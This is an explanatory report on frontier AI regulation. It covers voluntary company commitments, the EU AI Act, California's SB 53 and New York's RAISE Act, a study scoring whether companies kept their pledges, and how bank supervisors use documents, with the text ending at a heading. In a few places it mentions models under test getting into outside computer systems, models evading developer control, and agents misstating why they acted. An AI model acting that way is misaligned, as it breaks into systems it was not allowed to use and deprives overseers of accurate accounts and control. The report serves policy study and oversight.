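# From voluntary commitments to supervisory documentation duties for frontier AI developers

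## Voluntary commitments, disclosure laws and supervision

Frontier AI regulation requires developers of the most capable AI models to account for the severe risks those models could pose. It began with voluntary commitments in 2023 and 2024, when the leading companies told governments they would test their models for dangerous abilities and publish their methods. The European Union, California and New York have since made much of this a legal requirement, and EU officials can now demand the documents that support a company's public disclosures.

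### Frontier models and severe risks

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of what current systems can do. The same model may draft contracts, write software and answer questions about viruses, so its developer cannot foresee every use. Companies and legislators have drawn the boundary in different places. The commitments that the White House obtained in 2023 were aimed at models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier" (Ee and O'Brien, *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*), so they excluded every model then on sale. California and New York define frontier models as those trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold higher than the EU's, and put the heavier duties on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

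Both states' laws target what they call catastrophic risk. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the bill's text in an online archive of AI policy documents, defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident and involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had done it. The definition covers models that a company only stores or uses in-house. It excludes information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere, and it does not count a fall in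 share prices as property damage. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains the same definition.

These numbers define how severe the outcome must be but not how likely, so a developer still has to decide whether an incident with 51 victims is "foreseeable and material" for a model that has so far hurt nobody. Under the single-incident rule, a large number of small, separate frauds would seem to fall outside the definition, whatever their combined total.

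EU law uses a broader term, systemic risk, and gives no casualty figure. Article 3 in the European Commission's edition of the *AI Act*, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale to the products and services built on the models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes these risks more plainly, listing incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, cyberattacks, loss of human control over models, harmful manipulation, and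 threats to fundamental rights. The last two have no counterpart in the state definitions. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the AI Act builds the uncertainty about such risks into the law, as a flexible category that is hard to pin down, instead of resolving it. A developer who wants to know in advance what to test for can fairly complain about this, but an official facing a kind of harm that nobody listed in 2024 may be glad of the flexibility.

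### Chronology, 2023 to 2027

- On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to have people inside and outside the firm attack their models in search of weaknesses (red-teaming), to guard the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and to publish more about what their models could and could not do. Ee and O’Brien observed that the text did not explain how red-teaming results would affect the decision to release a model.
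- On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, companies filled part of that hole. As AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records, each signatory undertook to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework was to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and the company would not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below them. The announcement named 16 companies; the Washington think tank CSIS counts 20 signatories.
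- On 2 August 2025 the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply, a date that the European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms.
- On 1 January 2026 California's SB 53 took effect. Governor Gavin Newsom had signed it on 29 September 2025, after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025).
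- On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce the model duties. For the year in between, developers had owed them to an authority that could not yet penalise a breach.
- On 1 January 2027 New York's RAISE Act takes effect. Governor Kathy Hochul first signed it on 19 December 2025, the occasion of Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025), and signed the final version on 27 March 2026, as the law firm Wiley reports in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

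The state laws that passed resemble the voluntary commitments that came before them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares nine sets of rules and commitments, finds that the most demanding state proposals failed while those close to existing industry practice became law. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely; neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires this. Federal action could also override the state laws. A week before Hochul first signed the RAISE Act, President Trump signed an executive order meant to override state AI laws, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

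### Four arrangements

What happens to a company that does nothing? The answer separates four arrangements that people often run together under the word "regulation".

Breaking a voluntary commitment has no legal consequences. A company that signed at the Seoul summit and never published a framework would face criticism, perhaps from the host governments, but no official could fine it or order it to publish.

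Under SB 53, a disclosure law, a large developer that fails to publish a safety framework risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only California's Attorney General can seek in court. The developer still largely decides what goes into the framework. It must describe how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but no official approves the thresholds or can order it to lower them. SB 53 goes beyond disclosure by making it illegal for a large developer to depart from its own framework, which also gives the developer a reason to promise less.

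Under supervision, a developer that stays silent can expect questions from officials, who continuously see information that the public does not and have discretion over how to respond. Banks have been supervised this way for generations, and the EU now provides an example for frontier models. Under *Article 91* in the European Commission's edition of the AI Act, the Commission may ask a developer for the documentation that the law requires it to draw up, and for any further information the Commission needs to assess compliance. The request must state its purpose, a deadline and the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. The Commission may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer first. *Article 93* in the same edition also allows the Commission to request that a developer reduce a systemic risk about which an evaluation has raised serious concern, or that it restrict,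 withdraw or recall a model, which stays on the market until the Commission acts.

Licensing reverses the default. A company may not operate until it has applied and an official has approved. None of the three laws requires a frontier developer to obtain approval before releasing a model, so the example here is a proposal. OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS. The US government came close to the idea in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model reportedly able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, spoke of a possible order under which models would be "released in the wild after they've been proven safe". The order issued in June instead created a voluntary scheme in which participating companies give the government access to models before release.

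New York's act requires large frontier developers to register but does not license them. None may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file, and each must pay a share of the cost of running the office that receives the statement. The statement covers the company's identity, addresses, owners and contact persons, and the act contains no approval step. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. The office's rulemaking power matters more, because the office may consider additional reporting requirements where they would help safety and transparency. New York could therefore move some way from disclosure towards supervision without a new statute, though it is unclear whether it will.

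### Who reads the documents

All three laws rely on documents. Some are public, some go to an authority in confidence, and others stay in the developer's files until someone asks for them.

| Reader | California and New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Safety framework; transparency report for each new model | Summary of the content used to train the model |
| The authority, in confidence | Internal-use summary; critical safety incident report | Model report; serious incident report |
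| Nobody, until someone asks | Unredacted originals of published documents | Technical documentation |

Rivals, researchers and journalists may notice a weak threshold or a missing test in a published document, which gives the developer a reason to withhold parts of it. Both states allow redactions necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Neither act sets out a procedure for officials to request that version.

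The confidential filings contain the information a company would be least willing to publish. The internal-use summary covers catastrophic risks from models that the company uses itself, which may include unreleased models. It is due every three months unless the developer is on another schedule. The EU's model report describes one model's risks, tests and safeguards. California and New York exempt the internal-use summaries and the incident reports from public-records requests. The public will get yearly anonymised totals of incidents, starting in January 2027 in California and January 2028 in New York. Outsiders therefore cannot catch an official's misreading of a filing, though they might catch a misreading of a published framework.

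The EU's technical documentation is the clearest example of a document that developers keep on file. Under *Article 53* of the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu), a developer must record how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found, keep the record up to date, and give it to the AI Office on request. This duty may improve the developer's own record-keeping, but the AI Office learns nothing from the record until it requests a copy.

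### The authorities

- The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, with support from a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts.
- California's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, receives the incident reports and internal-use summaries.
- California's Attorney General brings the court cases and receives reports from employees who believe that a developer is endangering the public or breaking the law.
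- New York's Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), which Hochul announced early in 2026 according to the National Law Review's *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda* (2026), sits in the Department of Financial Services and handles registration and reporting.
- New York's Attorney General sues over violations and in November 2026 announced a dedicated unit for the purpose, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports.
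- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US federal body, evaluates models before release under agreements with five developers.

### The information gap

Each of these officials starts out knowing much less about a model than its developer does. The developer chose and ran the tests, knows which ones it skipped, and can watch its own staff use the model for months before a customer sees it, while the official relies on what the developer wrote. When SB 53 passed, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* argued that governments need developers to disclose what their systems can do and how they manage the risks, because otherwise governments cannot track those risks or respond to them. Legislators in both states had reached a similar view, finding that the major developers had already adopted published frameworks as good practice, but that not all of them were reporting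 consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

A duty to report only partly closes this gap. California's Office of Emergency Services receives a summary of an assessment that the developer carried out using its own framework and thresholds, and SB 53 gives the office no power to demand the full assessment. The AI Office has that power, but its request must specify what information it wants. Officials who have never seen the full list of tests will struggle to identify a missing one. The structured dialogue may help because it lets officials find out what exists before they draft the formal request.

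Limited staffing makes supervision harder. New York's oversight office got its first full-time hire in September 2026, little more than three months before the RAISE Act takes effect (Spangler 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The Attorney General's unit was still recruiting in mid-November. The AI Office has brought in outside expertise through its panel and a lead scientific adviser from Oxford, Alessandro Abate. But even a well-staffed office would have to judge a model largely from tests the developer selected and documents it wrote, with no routine way to learn what the developer left out.

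## Judging whether voluntary commitments were kept

When a company makes a voluntary commitment, the public has even less information to work with than these officials do. A company that promised the White House in 2023 to guard its model weights did not have to tell anyone how it did so, and outsiders could examine only what it chose to publish. Outsiders can still check such promises roughly by turning the text into yes-or-no questions, searching for evidence on each and counting the answers.

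### Thirty questions for sixteen companies

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) assessed whether each company that signed the 2023 commitments had kept them. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023), and Apple in July 2024.

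The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, taking the wording of each from the commitments. For example, they split a long sentence in the seventh commitment, about managing the risks of AI, into four questions: does the company empower its trust and safety teams, advance safety research, advance privacy, and protect children? They then set a standard of proof for each question. To pass on trust and safety, a company had to name such a team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to act. Only Google and Inflection met this standard.

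The researchers accepted as evidence only what the companies had published about themselves by 31 December 2024, such as technical reports, usage policies and blog posts, and ignored leaks and press reports. Two of them separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator, giving a source and a quotation each time. They agreed on 363 pairs (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest. Two people answering at random would agree about half the time, so this agreement is weaker than it looks. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to the wording of the commitments and to doubt about how they applied to each company. If two careful readers with the same documents differ on one item in four, a company could probably defend its own reading of many commitments.

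The average company satisfied 53% of the indicators. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30, and Apple last with four. The averages for the eight commitments were far apart:

| Commitment | Average score | Behind the average |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 92% | Many companies passed because they make no such models |
| Public reporting | 64% | Every company reported what its model can do |
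| Research on societal risks | 55% | Two companies showed that they empower trust and safety teams |
| Information sharing | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they share non-public information with the government |
| Red-teaming | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic tested for every risk the commitment lists |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company passed on helping citizens understand AI |
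| Outside reporting of flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% | Ten or eleven companies scored zero |

The last row has two figures because the paper prints both. They differ because the text lists Palantir among the companies that scored zero, while the results table gives it full marks. This was the worst result on either figure, and it is serious because anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

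The July 2023 signatories averaged 69.0% and the September group 44.6%. (The individual scores printed for the September companies average nearer 43%, which does not materially affect the comparison.) This gap does not show that signing early made companies behave better. Inflection signed in July and scored 36.7%, the same as several of the September companies. The other six July signatories are the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier developers, and they averaged 74.4% against 40.7% for everyone else. All the companies had more than 15 months to publish something before the scoring. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July group's ordinary business fitted the commitments better, which seems right. A company that was already red-teaming its models in 2022 gets the same mark as one that started because of the promise, so the scores do not measure how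 much the promises changed companies' behavior.

### What silence proves

A zero in this study means the search found no company document good enough to earn the point. Whether the company broke a promise depends on what it had promised. Under the sixth commitment, companies promised to publish reports on their models' capabilities, limits and risks, so a company with no published report broke that commitment, unless the researchers overlooked the report. The other seven commitments did not include a promise to publish proof, so a company that protected its model weights very well but published nothing about how it did so would score zero.

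Security is also the subject where companies have the best excuse for saying little, since a detailed account of their defences would help attackers. Even so, each of the three points for protecting weights went to at least one company. OpenAI and Microsoft described secure research environments and access controls, and Anthropic said it had a programme against insider threats. Their competitors could presumably have said as much without danger.

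The scores can also overstate how well a company kept its commitments. Where a commitment was vague, the researchers gave the point for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if the company did something contradictory elsewhere. Meta got the point for protecting children because it partnered with two child-protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers were stricter about relevance. Salesforce got no point for its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws, because it did not specify that the scheme covered its AI systems.

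The commitments also covered only some models, which makes it harder to judge whether companies kept them. The July 2023 text applied only to models more powerful than any then released, while the September version applied to models more powerful than the signing company's own best model. Wang and colleagues sensibly scored each company's flagship model, but a company might have replied that the commitments did not cover its flagship.

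The obvious alternative is to ask the companies directly, as Melissa Heikkilä did for *MIT Technology Review* on the first anniversary of the commitments. Six of the seven original signatories answered. According to Wang and colleagues, she found progress on red-teaming and watermarking but less on information sharing and public reporting. Wang and colleagues later found much the same. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but Heikkilä relied on what the companies chose to tell her, so it does not establish what happened inside the firms.

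### What became of the Seoul frameworks

The Seoul commitments are easier to check because signatories committed to producing a safety framework by the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety* noted at the time that the signatories came from several continents and included China's Zhipu AI.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when they signed. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the days around the deadline. xAI met the deadline only with a draft. It promised a revised version within three months but published it about three months late, in August 2025. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted 12 companies with published frameworks in 2025, all among the 20 eventual signatories. By that count, six of the original 16 signatories had published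 nothing that qualified: IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu.

Later entries in this count need careful interpretation. California has required large frontier developers to publish a framework since 1 January 2026, so a document first published after that date may show only that the developer complied with the law.

Besides publishing a framework, which was the easy part, the signatories promised to hold back a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. Outsiders can test that promise only if a model reaches a threshold and the company admits it. They can, however, compare successive versions of a company's framework, and two of the leading companies have loosened theirs.

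OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk landscape had changed, publicly disclose the adjustment, and satisfy itself that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to stop training more capable models if it did not have adequate safeguards for them. Under the third version, released in February 2026, Anthropic no longer promises to do this regardless of what other developers do. It argued that if one careful developer paused while less careful ones carried on, the world could end up less safe. The third version also introduced regular published reports on the risks of Anthropic's models, which give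 outsiders some additional information.

Whether either company broke its commitment is debatable. Both still have a framework with thresholds, and both changed the text openly. But the Seoul commitment to hold back a dangerous model made no exception for what competitors might do, and both companies have since added one to their frameworks. Checking only whether a framework exists would have missed this change.

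The G7 countries tried to address the shortage of evidence by asking for regular reports. Their code of conduct for developers of advanced AI has 11 commitments, but companies did not sign it as they had signed the White House text. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, opened a reporting framework in which companies answer a common questionnaire about how they follow the code. It published the first 20 sets of answers that April. The common questions make it easier to compare companies and notice unanswered questions, though the companies are still reporting on themselves.

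### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Governments went on collecting promises after the first laws had taken effect. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX. The accord followed a run of incidents in which models under test had got into outside computer systems. Its text fills a single page and, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, calls for four layers of control:

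- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks and should ensure that models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
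- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and sees that the company acts on them.

The commitments of 2023 and 2024 were mostly about measures applied to a model, such as red-teaming, whereas the accord is about who inside the company checks whom, similar to the way large firms control their finances. The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

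The accord originally had no deadlines. The companies agreed to five on 3 December, at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The right-hand column below applies the White House study's method to these deadlines.

| Deadline | Promise | What would show that a company kept it |
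|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | A named head, with a description of the team's staff and authority |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name and the terms of the engagement |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | The announcement itself |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place | The text of the standards |
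| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check that the company is complying | The date of the meeting and the names of those who attended |

Companies have to announce only the roadmap. For the other four promises, outsiders will again depend on what each company decides to disclose, and a company's silence on 1 January will not prove that it has failed to hire anyone. The last promise is even weaker. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying that each company "will aim to" have the committee meet, so a company that tried and failed to find a date in January would have kept its promise.

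The deadlines are also in an odd order, with the auditors due a month before the standards. An auditor hired in December may have no agreed text to audit against, and in January each company will still be setting minimum standards for itself. As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Their reports go to a committee of the company's own board, and neither the four layers nor the December dates include a promise to publish them. How auditors get access to a model and stay independent of the company that pays them is a separate problem.

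Even so, the accord is better than the 2023 commitments in one respect. Whether a company has met the commitment to "hire an external auditor by 31 December" is a yes-or-no question, which was not true of the commitment to "advance privacy". An official task force is also taking an interest in the accord. When it began work in October, it told companies to report incidents of rogue behaviour and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It is unclear what the task force could do to a company that ignored it, other than embarrass the company or support a law.

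The text of the accord is public. In August 2026 the administration and the leading companies agreed on a voluntary framework for government review of frontier models, but *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government kept that text private. In September a group of advocates asked the president to release it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Until it is released, outsiders cannot list the questions they would need to answer to judge whether the framework was followed.

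### The Paris Call

Ten companies and six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. President Emmanuel Macron had gathered about 50 participants in Paris and online, including heads of government, researchers and leaders of major AI companies. Macron said afterwards that they backed independent public assessments of advanced models, faster sharing of alerts about serious incidents, and accountability for developers, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*.

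The signed text commits companies to rather less. It provides for outside testing "where appropriate", shared alerts about serious incidents, and mechanisms for shutting models down, but sets no deadlines and no common limit on risk. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the text lacked teeth. Because testing is expected only "where appropriate", a company that never commissions an outside test can say that none was appropriate, and no evidence would contradict it. Incident alerts are also hard to check, since a company that sends none may have had no incidents. The shutdown mechanism is the easiest of these promises to test because a company could demonstrate one to an official in an afternoon. This promise resembles the shutdown duty in SB 1047, a California bill that was vetoed.

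OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral were among the companies that signed the Paris declaration. Google and Meta did not sign it, though both had signed the White House accord six weeks earlier. Microsoft had not signed the accord. Neither the United States nor China joined the declaration. Its text, reproduced in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), says that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. That is a fair argument for a joint text, but it also makes the absence of these companies and countries matter more.

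### Arguments for and against voluntary commitments

Speed is the easiest advantage of voluntary commitments to demonstrate. In July 2023 the Center for AI Safety welcomed the first White House commitments as evidence that federal policymakers could "respond capably and quickly". The EU could not enforce its rules for the same kind of models until three years later. However, governments quickly obtained only signatures. Some 17 months after the first companies signed, the average company could show that it had done about half of what it had committed to do. The 2026 accord had no dates for its first two months.

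Defenders of the voluntary approach also value its flexibility. Companies can try different methods, aim for more than avoiding lawsuits, and follow the same practices in countries with different laws. This matters because nobody yet knows which tests work best. Wang and colleagues agree but argue that a commitment can leave the method open and still state its goal and what evidence would show success. They recommend that companies report on their progress, perhaps six months after signing. Anthropic already keeps a public page that lists each of its commitments and what it has done about it. Critics can use the page as a starting point, though it does not prove that Anthropic has kept every commitment.

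The claim that voluntary commitments prepare the way for law has held up well so far. The 2023 text was to apply until regulation on the same subjects came into force, and the Center for AI Safety hoped in *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety* that binding rules would follow. California and New York later adopted such rules. The accord's text states that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering this.

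Governments can also use voluntary commitments as a reason not to change the law. Trump coupled the accord with the view that AI companies should police themselves. Basu reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the president on AI, treated the accord as if it had finished the job, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". If companies write the first draft of a law, they are likely to leave out whatever they would find most burdensome.

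The best-supported objection is that nobody checks whether companies keep their commitments. The White House created no mechanism in 2023 to monitor what the companies did, and Wang and colleagues warn that a public pledge can give the illusion of action. Supporters of the accord can answer that it includes an outside auditor, which the 2023 text did not. This is an improvement for the board of directors, but it will be one for the public only if the companies publish what the auditors find.

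The other serious objection is that companies withdraw promises when competition makes them hard to keep, which is when they would matter most. The revisions by OpenAI and Anthropic support this, and both companies gave competitors' behaviour as a reason. Their defence has some merit, because the public may gain little if a careful developer stops and a careless one does not. But this is an argument for rules that bind every developer, which a voluntary commitment cannot do because any company may decline to sign. SB 53 partly does this by holding large developers to their published frameworks, though each developer still writes its own.

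## How bank supervisors obtain and use documents

Banks, like frontier developers, write most of the documents that officials use to judge them. A bank supervisor can also ask for the papers and data behind those documents, question the people who wrote them and tell the bank to fix any problems. Most of this happens in private, but outsiders can follow one case closely because the Federal Reserve published a long review of its supervision of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), along with many of the confidential letters, after the bank failed in March 2023.

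Three federal agencies supervise banks in the United States. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, supervises some state-chartered banks, including SVB, and the companies that own banks. It leaves daily supervision to its regional Reserve Banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, supervises most of the remaining state-chartered banks.

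### One supervisory cycle

The OCC examines each national bank in full once per supervisory cycle, generally every 12 to 18 months, according to its *Examinations*. Its handbook for examiners, *Bank Supervision Process* (2018), divides supervision into planning, discovery, correction and monitoring. These activities overlap at large banks because supervisors continue monitoring between examinations.

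Bank supervisors get much of their information from regular reports. Every bank files a quarterly financial statement in a standard format, and most of it is public. A large bank's supervisors also see the internal risk reports that its managers use, and they meet those managers regularly. The Federal Reserve calls this continuous monitoring, and its supervisors use what they learn to decide what the next examination should cover. By the end of 2022, Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) had a dedicated supervisory team of 15 people.

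Before an examination, supervisors send the bank a letter stating its subject and requesting documents, typically policies, committee minutes, audit reports and data. The OCC's *Community Bank Supervision*, an older handbook for small banks, includes a template "Standard Request Letter" as an appendix. A standard letter makes it easier to notice that a document does not exist, which is a difficulty for the EU's AI Office. An examiner who has sent the same request to many banks will see that one of them returned nothing under a heading where the others returned a plan. The Federal Reserve goes further at large banks with "horizontal" examinations, in which it asks several banks the same questions and compares their practices. It sent SVB the opening letter for its first horizontal liquidity review on 17 November 2022.

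Examiners then interview the people responsible for the documents, from the treasurer to the directors. They also use these conversations to share their own concerns. During SVB's governance examination in 2022, the lead supervisor met the incoming chair of the board and explained that the directors lacked experience of large banks.

Supervisors normally put their overall judgment of a bank into a rating once a year. Under the CAMELS scale, they mark banks from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient) on capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. The overall mark is not an average, so supervisors can mark down a profitable bank for bad management. For companies with more than $100 billion in assets, the Federal Reserve uses a separate four-grade scale for capital, for liquidity, and for governance and controls. At the time SVB failed, a company needed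 one of the top two grades in all three to count as "well managed", a legal status that affects which businesses it may enter or buy.

Supervisors record a specific weakness in a written finding. The Federal Reserve calls an ordinary finding a "matter requiring attention" and an urgent one a "matter requiring immediate attention". *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, a Federal Reserve document named for SVB's parent company, records that in November 2022 supervisors told SVB its interest-rate simulations were unreliable, because the model predicted a rise in interest income when that income had fallen. In May 2022 supervisors had issued three urgent findings and given SVB 90 days to respond. The response had to include the bank's own search for gaps that the examiners had missed. The 90 days were only for the response, since repairs can take years. One finding from June 2019, about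 oversight of the bank's technology, was still open when SVB failed.

If the bank does too little, the agency can escalate. It often begins with a memorandum of understanding, a confidential agreement in which the bank agrees to make specific changes. Under the Federal Reserve's rules in 2022, a single deficient grade created a presumption that the Federal Reserve would take an informal step of this kind. The agency can go further by issuing a formal order, which binds the bank and is normally published, or by imposing fines or taking action against individuals. The legal ground for a formal order is often an "unsafe or unsound practice", a phrase that no regulation defined until August 2026.

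### What confidentiality buys and costs

Ratings, findings and memoranda of understanding are "confidential supervisory information", which neither the agency nor the bank may normally publish. The usual argument for secrecy is that depositors who read about a poor rating might withdraw their money and cause the bank to fail. Secrecy also helps banks to be frank, especially as US law lets them give privileged legal documents to their supervisor without losing the privilege against anyone else. It also lets officials raise concerns before they have the proof they would need in court. AI developers have no depositors, so the case for keeping their filings confidential has to rest on candour and security.

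The drawback is that few people can check the supervisors. SVB's depositors and shareholders could not know that it had 31 open findings, which the Federal Reserve (2023) described as triple the average for similar banks. Federal Reserve Board staff in Washington did check the San Francisco Reserve Bank, which supervised SVB, but they rated its supervision of large banks "Strong" for 2022 and praised the ability of the team supervising SVB. These staff also took part in decisions about individual banks, which the Federal Reserve (2023) identifies as a potential conflict.

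The Federal Reserve (2023) released the SVB papers because it considered the failure exceptional. A witness affiliated with the Bank Policy Institute, a banking trade group, but speaking in a personal capacity, called the material "selective and incomplete" in testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023). The complaint is fair, because the agency chose which evidence about its own conduct to release. Secrecy also keeps the public from learning when a finding leads a bank to correct a problem in time, so nobody can calculate from the public record how often findings work. The rules on disclosing bank information may change, since the FDIC and the OCC had each proposed new ones by August 2026, according to the ABA Banking Journal.

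### The documents a bank writes about itself

Large banks use statistical models to price loans, estimate losses and measure their risks, and a bad model can mislead them for years. The *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), which the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC issued jointly in 2026, describes how banks should manage the risks of these models.

Under the guidance, a bank keeps an inventory of the models it uses or is developing, with enough information to understand the risks of each. Development begins with a clear statement of purpose. Users need to know the model's limits, because even an accurate model is dangerous if they apply it to the wrong task. The bank decides how much to scrutinize each model based on how much business depends on it and what it is for. A model that helps to meet a regulatory requirement generally ranks as riskier. The bank should also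 consider its models together, since several may rely on the same data or the same mistaken assumption.

Validation normally comes before a model's first use. Validators examine the design and assumptions, compare the model's output with actual outcomes, and check whether performance is getting worse as conditions change. The guidance calls for "effective challenge" by people who have the expertise to criticise the model, enough independence to be objective and enough standing in the organisation to get it changed. If a bank urgently needs to use a model before validation is complete, it should warn users about the model's limitations and consider restricting the model or monitoring it more closely. A purchased model is harder to validate because the vendor may keep the code and data secret, but the bank still has to understand it.

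SR 26-2 replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance, on 17 April 2026. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It creates no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for departing from it, but the agencies may still act if poor control of models leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice.

In a footnote, the agencies exclude generative AI (which produces text and other content) and agentic AI (which carries out tasks with some independence) from the guidance because they consider these models "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance covers other kinds of AI.

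The exclusion does not forbid banks to use generative AI or exempt them from other law. The agencies tell banks to use their own risk management to decide what controls such systems need. A bank that lets an AI agent place orders must therefore decide for itself how to validate the agent properly, and its examiner has no agreed text to compare that decision with. The exclusion covers the case that anyone adapting the banks' model documentation to frontier AI would need.

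They had grounds for doing so. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that existing controls assume that someone has written down the logic behind a decision, that the firm's reconciled books show the system's state, and that a validated version will behave the same way given the same inputs. Agents built on language models undermine all three assumptions. An agent's explanation may misstate why it acted, its memory carries beliefs from one session to the next, and the vendor may update the underlying model. A stated purpose, known limits and a critic with real standing would still be useful for such a system, but the tests that validate a credit model would not be enough.

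Banks also describe themselves through internal stress tests. These are separate from the Federal Reserve's capital stress test of the largest banks, which uses the Fed's own models and has published results. In an internal liquidity test, a bank estimates how much money would leave within, say, 30 or 90 days of a crisis and compares this with the cash it could raise in that time. If the outflow is larger, the difference is a shortfall. The bank chooses how fast to assume its depositors would leave, and the result depends heavily on that assumption.

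Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the largest banks must also write resolution plans, often called living wills, which explain how the company could go through bankruptcy without seriously damaging the financial system. Each plan has a public part and a confidential part. If the Federal Reserve and the FDIC jointly decide that a plan is not credible, the bank must revise it. If the revision also fails, they may impose stricter capital or liquidity requirements or restrict the bank's growth. A bank with a complicated structure may have to simplify it before it can write a credible plan.

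### The three lines

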